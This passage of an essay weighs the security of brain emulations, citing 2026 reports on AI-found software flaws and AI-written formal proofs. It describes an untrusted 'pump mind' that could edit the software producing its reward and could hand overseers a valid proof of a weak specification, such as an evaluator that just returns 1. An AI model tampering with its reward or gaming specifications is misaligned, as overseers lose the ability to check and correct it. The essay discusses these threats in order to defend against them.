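Brain emulations are hypothetical minds made by scanning a brain and running a copy as software. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger from emulation depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if computing time is easy to steal.

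The same balance affects whether researchers should publish the technology. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They point to arguments that computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend open research and open-source software.

An emulation could itself be the attacker. Anyone who controlled its computer, which might include the emulation, could edit whatever part of the software produced its feelings of reward. Whether protection for that part would hold depends on how easily attackers can find flaws and how easily defenders can rule them out, and AI has recently changed both.

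### Finding flaws and proving their absence

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that since April 2026, companies and governments have not been able to repair software flaws as quickly as AI discovers them. Flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that one AI model had found. A series of outages in November suggested that hurried repairs were also breaking things.

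*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) also found that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Kovacs's news report on that analysis, *Google* (2026), adds that the flaws AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

Disclosed flaws are often reported so that others can fix them, so these figures don't show that attackers are winning. If the pump engineers search a small evaluator with the best available AI and fix what they find, the mind will have fewer flaws to discover. They will have more trouble with large programs that change every week, because each change can add new flaws.

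Proofs also take much less work than they used to. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that the original seL4 proof took half a person-day per line of code, and predicts that AI will bring this kind of verification into ordinary software development. At the original seL4 rate, a 500-line evaluator would need 250 person-days.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* shows how well AI could verify software by July 2026. Besides the 318 statements mentioned earlier, its agent proved all 4,257 in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that share memory. A single Iris proof can take an expert days. The agent also proved 217 statements about the safety of standard libraries for the programming language Rust. Earlier systems had proved about 12% to 48% of the statements they attempted, which were mostly easier.

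The agent had up to 30 tries at each proof, and the software around it rejected attempts to leave a proof unfinished, drop a statement or assume the conclusion. The pump engineers would need the same safeguards against a mind they don't trust.

A proof is particularly valuable against an attacker who keeps trying. If the engineers fix enough flaws to reduce the chance of success per attempt from one in a million to one in ten million, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one of a million attempts will succeed. A proof that no message can make the evaluator write outside its own memory covers every message the mind could send.

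But the mind can still attack whatever the proof leaves out. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a program for compressing data. The test used fuzzing, which means running a program on many unusual inputs, and found a memory error in supporting software that every Lean program runs on but the proof hadn't covered.

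*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends using AI as a tireless but fallible writer of proofs, with a checker that isn't an AI to verify them. It warns against carelessly letting the AI write the specifications too. The pump mind could give a valid proof that its new evaluator always returns a number between 0 and 1, even if the evaluator were just "return 1". The engineers should therefore write the specification themselves and test it on old flow records, including days when most of the pumps were broken.
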